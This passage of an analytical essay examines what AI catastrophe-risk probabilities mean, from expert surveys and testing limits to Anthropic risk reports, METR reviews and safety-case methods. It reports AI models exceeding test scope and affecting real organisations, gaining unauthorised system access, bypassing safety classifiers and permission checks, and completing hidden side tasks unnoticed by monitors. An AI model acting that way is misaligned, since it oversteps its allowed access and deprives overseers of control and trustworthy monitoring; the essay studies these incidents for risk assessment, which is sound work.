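The two expert surveys don't contradict each other, because they measure different outcomes. Ten per cent of humanity is over 800 million people, whereas a large financial loss with no deaths could count as catastrophic in the second survey. Press coverage can blur this distinction. Scribner's article about how AI could kill everyone includes a chart from the second survey that shows 21.5 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities. The article also gives Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate as 10 to 25 per cent for "a catastrophic outcome", while the Forecasting Research Institute describes the 25 per cent as a chance of human extinction.

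Hubinger and the panel, however, probably do disagree. If AI kills everyone within a decade of 2026, it will also have killed 10 per cent of people before 2050. Anyone who gives the first event a probability above 10 per cent must therefore give the second at least the same probability, which is more than five times the panel's figure. The gap might be narrower than this suggests, because Hubinger's figure may assume poor safeguards and the panel's event requires AI to be the direct cause. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that in one popular scenario AI only helps people design a virus, and the virus does the killing. Someone could expect that scenario and still give the panel's question a low probability.

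One check is for coherence, the requirement that a forecaster's probabilities obey the rules of arithmetic. The language models pass one simple test, since their 6 per cent for a catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 is below their 8.5 per cent for one from any cause. Their median for the next 12 months is only 0.01 per cent, which implies that the yearly risk will grow quickly. The models also forecast how capable the leading AI will be in March 2027, and they put the risk by 2030 about 1.4 times higher if it exceeds that forecast. Anyone can then check the capability forecast and see whether the models revise the risk accordingly, but coherence can't show that their original risk estimate was right.

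The spread among forecasters shows that the available evidence isn't enough to make people agree, but not that the risk is small or that every estimate is equally good. Agreement would also be weak evidence that an estimate is right. The four language models' forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent, but the models learned from much of the same text, so their forecasts are not independent. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a better reason to take them seriously, which is that a model matched the best human forecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026. That is evidence of skill on questions with known answers, but the answer for 2050 won't be known for another 24 years.

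### How much evidence lies behind a number

A single percentage also doesn't show how much its author knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die. We have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, the share among the sides we have seen. But we know of only one star among the six sides, so the evidence supports a chance of just 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Looking at the hidden sides would close the gap between Belief and Plausibility.

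For AI, Lohn suggests asking experts how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain that it won't, and how much they don't know. An expert who answers 25, 75 and 0 per cent would give a probability of 25 per cent. An expert who answers 0.1, 0.3 and 99.6 per cent would give the same probability if they divided the unknown part in the same proportion as the known part, but they have almost no evidence for it.

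This addresses the complaint about false precision, but it makes checking harder. The second expert's range runs from 0.1 to 99.7 per cent, so almost no outcome would be evidence against it. A developer deciding whether to release a model can do little with that range except look for more evidence or choose the safer option.

### When the safety argument might be wrong

A very small probability raises a further problem, because the argument for it might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this in connection with fears that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. If a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the risk if its argument is sound. Let *p* be this risk, *q* the chance that the argument is flawed, and *r* the risk if it is. The argument is either sound or flawed, so the total probability is

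*P* = (1 − *q*) × *p* + *q* × *r*.

Take *p* = 10⁻⁹ and suppose that *q* and *r* are both one in a thousand. Then

*P* = 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The total is a thousand times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. With the same *q* and *r*, the effect depends on the size of the stated risk:

| Stated risk *p* | Total risk *P* |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100 |
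| 1 in a million | About 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million |
| 0 | 1 in a million |

Flaws therefore hardly matter for a claim of 1 per cent, but they determine how far a claim of one in a billion can be trusted. Lowering *p* further, even to zero, barely changes the overall probability. Ord and colleagues agree that a mistake can also mean the true risk is lower than stated, but when *p* is tiny, almost any plausible *r* is larger.

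A *q* of one in a thousand may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite a finding of errors in about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Most of those were rounding or copying errors, which need not invalidate an argument.

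They break soundness into three parts: the background theory is adequate, the model applies it properly, and the calculations are correct. For a bound from testing an AI model, the theory might be the statistics of independent trials, the model might be the assumption that test prompts resemble real ones, and the calculations would include the software that scores the answers. If an assessor is 99.9 per cent sure of the theory and the calculations but only 90 per cent sure that the prompts are representative, the chance that all three hold is 0.999 × 0.9 × 0.999, or about 90 per cent. With *q* at 10 per cent and *r* still at one in a thousand, the total risk is about one in 10,000, however low the calculated figure.

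The value of *r* is usually the hardest to estimate. A sensible choice is the probability the assessor would assign without the argument. For an untested model from recipe A, this would be 1 per cent, so a *q* of one in a thousand gives a total of at least one in 100,000. If nobody can put any limit on *r*, the only safe value is 1, and *P* becomes (1 − *q*)*p* + *q*. An assessor who is 99.9 per cent sure of a one-in-a-billion bound can then support a total of only about one in a thousand. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies the engineering version of this problem, in which an expert is only partly confident of a claim about a program's reliability.

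The remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With *r* at one in a thousand, their flaws add only one in a billion to the total. But independence is as hard to achieve for arguments as for computer programs. A test of a model and an analysis of its weights might both rely on the same catastrophe detector, and if the detector misses a kind of harm, both will fail.

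### A million years of testing

Engineers tried to avoid such arguments by measuring tiny failure rates directly. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A program that just meets this target fails about once in 10 billion hours, so one copy would run for an average of more than a million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

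Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from how one program's failures changed as its programmers removed faults. The program would meet the target once they had removed 23 faults, but the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing takes less time when a system acts rarely and testers can run it quickly. If it makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to about 1.3 years. This approach might suit an AI model that makes a few important decisions, but not a chatbot that answers a billion queries a day.

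Butler and Finelli count failures over inputs to a fixed program, as the first view does. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit for credences. Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing and we start with no idea of its failure rate λ, treating all values as equally plausible. The chance of surviving *t*₀ hours at rate λ is e^(−λ*t*₀), so our credence that it will survive another *t* hours is

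∫e^(−λ(*t*₀ + *t*)) dλ / ∫e^(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*),

where both integrals run over all positive rates. When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, we would first have to watch it run for a billion hours.

A person can start with a stronger belief, but Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand must more or less believe in the million before testing begins. Past successes rarely justify such a belief. If a developer's methods have worked *n* times out of *n* and we began with no idea how often they work, our credence that they will work next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After twenty safe models in a row, we would still give the next one a 4.5 per cent chance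 of being unsafe, even assuming it is no more dangerous than the earlier ones.

The limits on testing are therefore a problem for both frequencies and credences, but in different ways. A model's failure rate can be one in a billion, or zero, even if nobody can demonstrate it. But a credence of one in a billion is a claim about the strength of the evidence, so if the evidence isn't that strong, the credence is unjustified even if the model never fails. A proof or a good analysis of the weights could justify a smaller credence than testing can, but the chance that it contains a flaw limits how small the credence can be. This limit hardly affects a credence of 1 or 10 per cent, but anyone who states one has to answer Gold's complaint by giving reasons that other people can examine.

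Faster computers have since made much longer tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that this shifts the doubt to other questions, such as whether the program that judges the test results is reliable. They say they did not set a fixed numerical limit, since what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence. If nobody can demonstrate that a system meets its required failure rate, they advise not deploying it, deploying it while admitting that confidence is limited, or openly setting a looser requirement for its early years, which makes the decision a political one about acceptable risk.

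## What published safety claims assert

Testing can't show that a large AI model's rate of catastrophic failure is as low as one in a billion, and companies deploy such models anyway. When they publish a judgement of the remaining risk, they often give only an adjective. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low". To compare this rating with a bound such as one in a million, we need to know what varies, what stays fixed, what period the claim covers and whose uncertainty it expresses.

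### What "low" covers

As of July 15, 2026, Anthropic's rating applies to Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the definitions behind it. Roughly, a model is misaligned when it performs a computation that could influence its output and that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Honest mistakes don't count. Risk is the expected total of unprevented catastrophic harm from such computations. For each type of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies three factors: the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to stop.

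This expectation is an average over inputs, sampled outputs and whatever Anthropic doesn't know about the weights, which are themselves fixed. The July date determines which models the rating covers and how recent the evidence is, but not how long people will use the models, and expected harm grows with use. Expected harm can also be the same for a small chance of a huge disaster and a certain smaller one. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people has the same expected death toll as the certain death of 8,000.

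Anthropic's supporting claims use several of the four views. One claim is that the training processes used for these models were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. This is a credence about how the training runs turned out, since they had already finished, although it is worded like a failure rate over runs. Another claim is that such misalignment is unlikely "given our alignment assessment", which is a probability given the evidence, the fourth view. Anthropic also draws on its experience with earlier models, which serve as a reference class.

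Anthropic considers it somewhat likely that safeguards would limit the harm even if a model had widespread misalignment that nobody had noticed. Mowshowitz disputes this, arguing that misalignment nobody has noticed has probably escaped the safeguards too. If there is a 1 per cent chance of such misalignment, and safeguards stop 90 per cent of the harm as they normally would with a misaligned model, the expected loss is 1 per cent of the remaining 10 per cent, or 0.1 per cent of the full harm. If safeguards stop only 10 per cent of the harm because they have already missed the misalignment, the expected loss rises to 0.9 per cent.

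### A rating that rose while the weights stayed the same

Anthropic rated the alignment risk as very low when it released Mythos 5, but the August report, which covers the same model, rates it as "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next release, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, says the company raised the rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had increased its uncertainty, though its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. The weights of Mythos 5 had not changed, so the increase reflects what Anthropic had learned about its models and how much it trusted its own reasoning.

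Anthropic considers its evidence about Mythos 5.1 somewhat weaker than its evidence about Mythos 5, partly because employees had used the newer model less. Less use gives people fewer chances to notice a danger, but it doesn't make the model more dangerous.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the part of the August report about models that automate research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that "catastrophic risks from July 15th models were low", but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the equivalent section in the February report, concluding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low". That criticism concerns the evidence for the rating, so it could be right even if the models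 were harmless.

A second opinion adds less if it rests on the same evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers would probably have missed any important fact it omitted. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's position as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low.

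Some risk ratings only rank models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. A rise from one in a billion to one in a million would fit that description, and so would a rise from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000.

### Counts of smaller failures

The same companies also publish frequencies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

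Here the weights stay fixed, and the model's actions vary from run to run. The model took unsanctioned actions in 21 per cent of runs. If the runs were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval would extend from about 11 to 35 per cent. This calculation doesn't use any credence about hidden goals. However, the rate comes from one kind of test, and none of the nine runs with unsanctioned actions caused a catastrophe.

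Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 during internal use gives another frequency. It caught the model getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launching other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions (fewer than 100 per million). This counts only the cases that the monitoring caught, so the actual rate could be higher if the model tried to hide its behaviour in ordinary use. In LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 succeeded in up to 22 per cent of attempts.

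The choice of denominator can greatly change a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access and found three of the cases, or one in 47,000. It then found the fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar or worse severity. Four cases in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but many of those transcripts came from tasks unrelated to hacking.

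The 3/*n* rule, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate after zero failures in *n* trials, requires independent trials from one distribution. Counting zero catastrophes in 481 million transcripts would give a bound of about six in a billion, but these transcripts came from several models in many test and training environments, so the bound would not apply to any one model. It would also depend on the search noticing every serious case.

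### Claims about whole classes of models

Some published claims don't hold the weights fixed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic meant this claim to cover future models too, if they met certain conditions. A claim about a class of models could mean that every model in the class is safe enough, or that the models are safe enough on average. Under recipe A, the claim about the average could be true even if one model in 100 was certain to cause a catastrophe.

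Anthropic (2025) considered its evidence strongly reassuring about harm that would require a model to work reliably for a long time without detection, but less reassuring about harm from one-off actions. Monitors have fewer chances to notice a single action than a long plan, so the evidence is weakest for a model that behaves well until one rare opportunity to cause harm.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would operate outside the companies' control. The assessment window ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. Stating these dates prevents readers from mistaking a judgement about the agents of March for one about those of December.

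The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with high capability in certain areas. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework doesn't specify how unlikely such harm must be, so OpenAI must judge what counts as sufficient.

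California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model evading its developer's control or giving expert help with a biological weapon. The definition covers a model's development, storage, use and deployment, so it does not specify one set of weights or a distribution of inputs. It gives no numerical probability for "material". It also depends on what people could know, since a dangerous fault that nobody could have foreseen would not be a "foreseeable" risk.

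| Claim | What varies | What stays fixed | Period | Whose uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: alignment risk is "low" | Inputs, outputs, possible hidden faults | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Evidence up to July 15, 2026; length of use left open | Anthropic's |
| METR: risk from automated research was low | Inputs, outputs, possible effects | Models of July 15, 2026 | As of that date | METR's |
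| Anthropic: unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs | The model's actions in each run | Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards | The tests | None in the count itself |
| Anthropic: workarounds in under 0.01% of completions | Tasks and outputs | Mythos 5.1 and the monitoring | Internal use | Doubt about missed cases |
| OpenAI: safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk | Users, attackers, outputs | The model with its safeguards | Left open | OpenAI's |
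| SB 53: "foreseeable and material risk" | Models and what developers do with them | The types of harm | Left open | That of whoever must foresee the risk |

A safety claim about one set of weights has to specify the model's safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block dangerous requests. Anthropic says it has found no critical jailbreak (a way around those safeguards) for Fable 5.1, and considers its cyber safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to defeat. These claims concern adversaries, as in the second view, but they cover how far known attackers have got and don't bound what every possible attacker could do.

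### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case puts the reasons for such a judgement into a structured argument, so that critics can attack each step. *Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, proposes four main kinds of argument for the safety of advanced AI: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. An argument from inability doesn't need to specify an input distribution, because a model that can't design a virus can't do so on any prompt. An argument from trustworthiness has to cover prompts that nobody has tried.

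In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues used an established assurance method to examine how confident anyone can be in the conclusion of an argument that a model could not give dangerous help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to quantify their confidence, although trying to do so exposed ways to improve the argument. They also proposed having language models act as a panel of experts estimating confidence in individual claims, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce, though the estimates could still share a mistake.

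Anthropic's August report has a similar structure. Much of it depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

Arguments that all assume the models cannot hide their behaviour are not independent. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the models can hide it, there is at least a 5 per cent chance that all of these arguments fail together, however many there are.

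### A proof about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in 2024 by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes replacing much of this judgement with proof. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The proof may show that harm is impossible or only that its probability is below some limit.

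For example, an AI might control the valves in a chemical plant. The world model *M* contains the physics of the tanks, the chance that each valve sticks and the range of orders that operators might give. The verifier proves that the probability of an explosion within a year is at most ε, whatever the operators order. The probability is over valves sticking at random, while the controller is fixed and the operators are treated as adversarial. Because the proof covers every case in *M*, nobody has to sample a billion years of operation.

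The guarantee applies to the real plant only as far as *M* matches it. Let η be the largest difference between the probability that *M* gives any event and the event's true probability, under the same orders. Then

P(explosion in the real plant) ≤ ε + η.

If ε is one in a billion but *M* leaves out an earthquake that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of striking each year and would certainly cause an explosion, the true risk is at least a million times the proved figure. The proof is still correct for the world *M* describes, but that world doesn't include the earthquake, just as the test inputs in the first view's example didn't include the year 2032.

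Dalrymple and colleagues' approach makes the remaining doubt easier to locate, because critics can check the world model for missing hazards without having to understand every weight in the AI. This is more practical for a chemical plant than for a chatbot whose answers influence millions of people, because the chatbot's world model would have to include what those people might do.

### The four views in one claim

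A complete claim about one model can give each kind of probability its own place:

*With credence at least 1 − δ, the weights are such that, against every adversary in a stated class, the chance of catastrophe over inputs and sampling in a stated period is at most ε.*

The credence comes from the fourth view, the adversary from the second, and the chance over inputs and sampling from the first. The third view supplies evidence for the credence. For example, the developer could start from how often the training recipe yields dangerous models, or from a bound such as Theorem 5.26, and revise that figure after testing the particular model.

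To get a single number, call the weights good if they meet the condition and bad if they don't. Let *b* be our credence that they are bad, so *b* ≤ δ. For any adversary in the class,

P(catastrophe) = (1 − *b*) × P(catastrophe | good) + *b* × P(catastrophe | bad).

The first conditional probability is at most ε, and the second can't exceed 1. Therefore

P(catastrophe) ≤ (1 − *b*) × ε + *b* × 1 ≤ ε + δ.

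If δ, the term for doubt about the weights, is 2 per cent and ε is one in a million, the bound is 2.0001 per cent, and δ accounts for 99.995 per cent of it.

| δ | ε | Bound on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 in a million | 2.0001% |
| 2% | 1 in a billion | 2.0000001% |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 1.0001% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 2 in a million |

Making ε a thousand times smaller reduces the total by only about one part in 20,000, while halving δ almost halves it. Establishing the smaller ε could also take far more testing. If the stated period includes a million uses, the 3/*n* rule requires about 3 trillion tests without a failure for an ε of one in a million, and about 3,000 trillion for one in a billion.

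More sampling can reduce δ, but only the part that comes from an unlucky test sample. Suppose δ is 2 per cent, made up of a 0.1 per cent chance that the test sample was misleading by chance, a 1 per cent chance that the model responds to a trigger missing from the tests, and a 0.9 per cent chance that the catastrophe detector misses some kind of harm. Unlimited sampling from the same distribution with the same detector would still leave 1.9 per cent. To reduce that, the developer would need a wider test distribution, a better detector or some way to read the weights.

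The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that bad weights always cause a catastrophe. If they cause one with probability at most *r* during the period, the bound falls to ε + δ*r*, which is close to the earlier formula for flawed safety arguments. A developer who uses an *r* below 1 has to justify it, which is hard if nobody knows what the hidden fault is.

If the same model runs for *n* such periods, and the ε limit holds in each, the bound becomes δ + *n*ε, because the doubt about the weights counts only once. With the original figures, 1,000 periods raise the bound only from 2.0001 to 2.1 per cent.

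The order of the words in a safety claim also matters. Suppose exactly one of 100 prompts makes a model fail catastrophically, nobody knows which, and 100 attackers each send a different prompt. We can be 99 per cent sure that any particular attacker will fail, but one of them is certain to succeed. The claim must therefore put the credence first and apply it to the statement that the weights withstand every adversary in the class. If someone outside the class might attack, perhaps with a leaked prompt, the probability of that must be added to δ + ε.

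### Are these claims about knowledge at bottom?

One could conclude that every safety claim about a one-shot catastrophe is ultimately epistemic. The ratings above support this. Anthropic raised its rating because its uncertainty had grown, and METR objected to an earlier one because the argument for it was inadequate. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, and would have been less confident without several weeks of deployment free of major incidents. Those weeks gave METR more reason to think the model was safe without making it any safer.

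The counts do not depend on what anyone believes about Mythos 5. Nine of 43 runs went beyond the scope of the test, and another laboratory with the same model and test could try to reproduce that rate. But the counts cover smaller failures that can happen many times. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from them also requires judging how unsanctioned actions in a test relate to catastrophic ones in deployment, and the counts cannot determine that relationship.

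The thesis is weaker when a model's failures resemble one another and differ mainly in severity. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in a million answers, and experience shows that one in a thousand users who receive such instructions acts on them. If both rates stay steady, the chance that an answer leads a user to act on dangerous instructions is one in a billion, and most of the uncertainty is ordinary chance. Someone still has to assign a credence to the rates staying steady, but that credence may be easy to defend.

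A more useful test of whether a claim is epistemic is which term dominates the combined bound. Calling a claim epistemic merely because someone has to believe it would be misleading, since the chance of rolling a six would then be epistemic too. If δ is 0.1 per cent and ε is 5 per cent, the main danger is a known failure rate, and the developer should improve the model or use it less. If δ is 2 per cent and ε is one in a million, the main danger is a fault the model may already have, and the developer should look for it. Either risk could be described as "low", so a reader who sees only that word can't tell which of these the developer should do.
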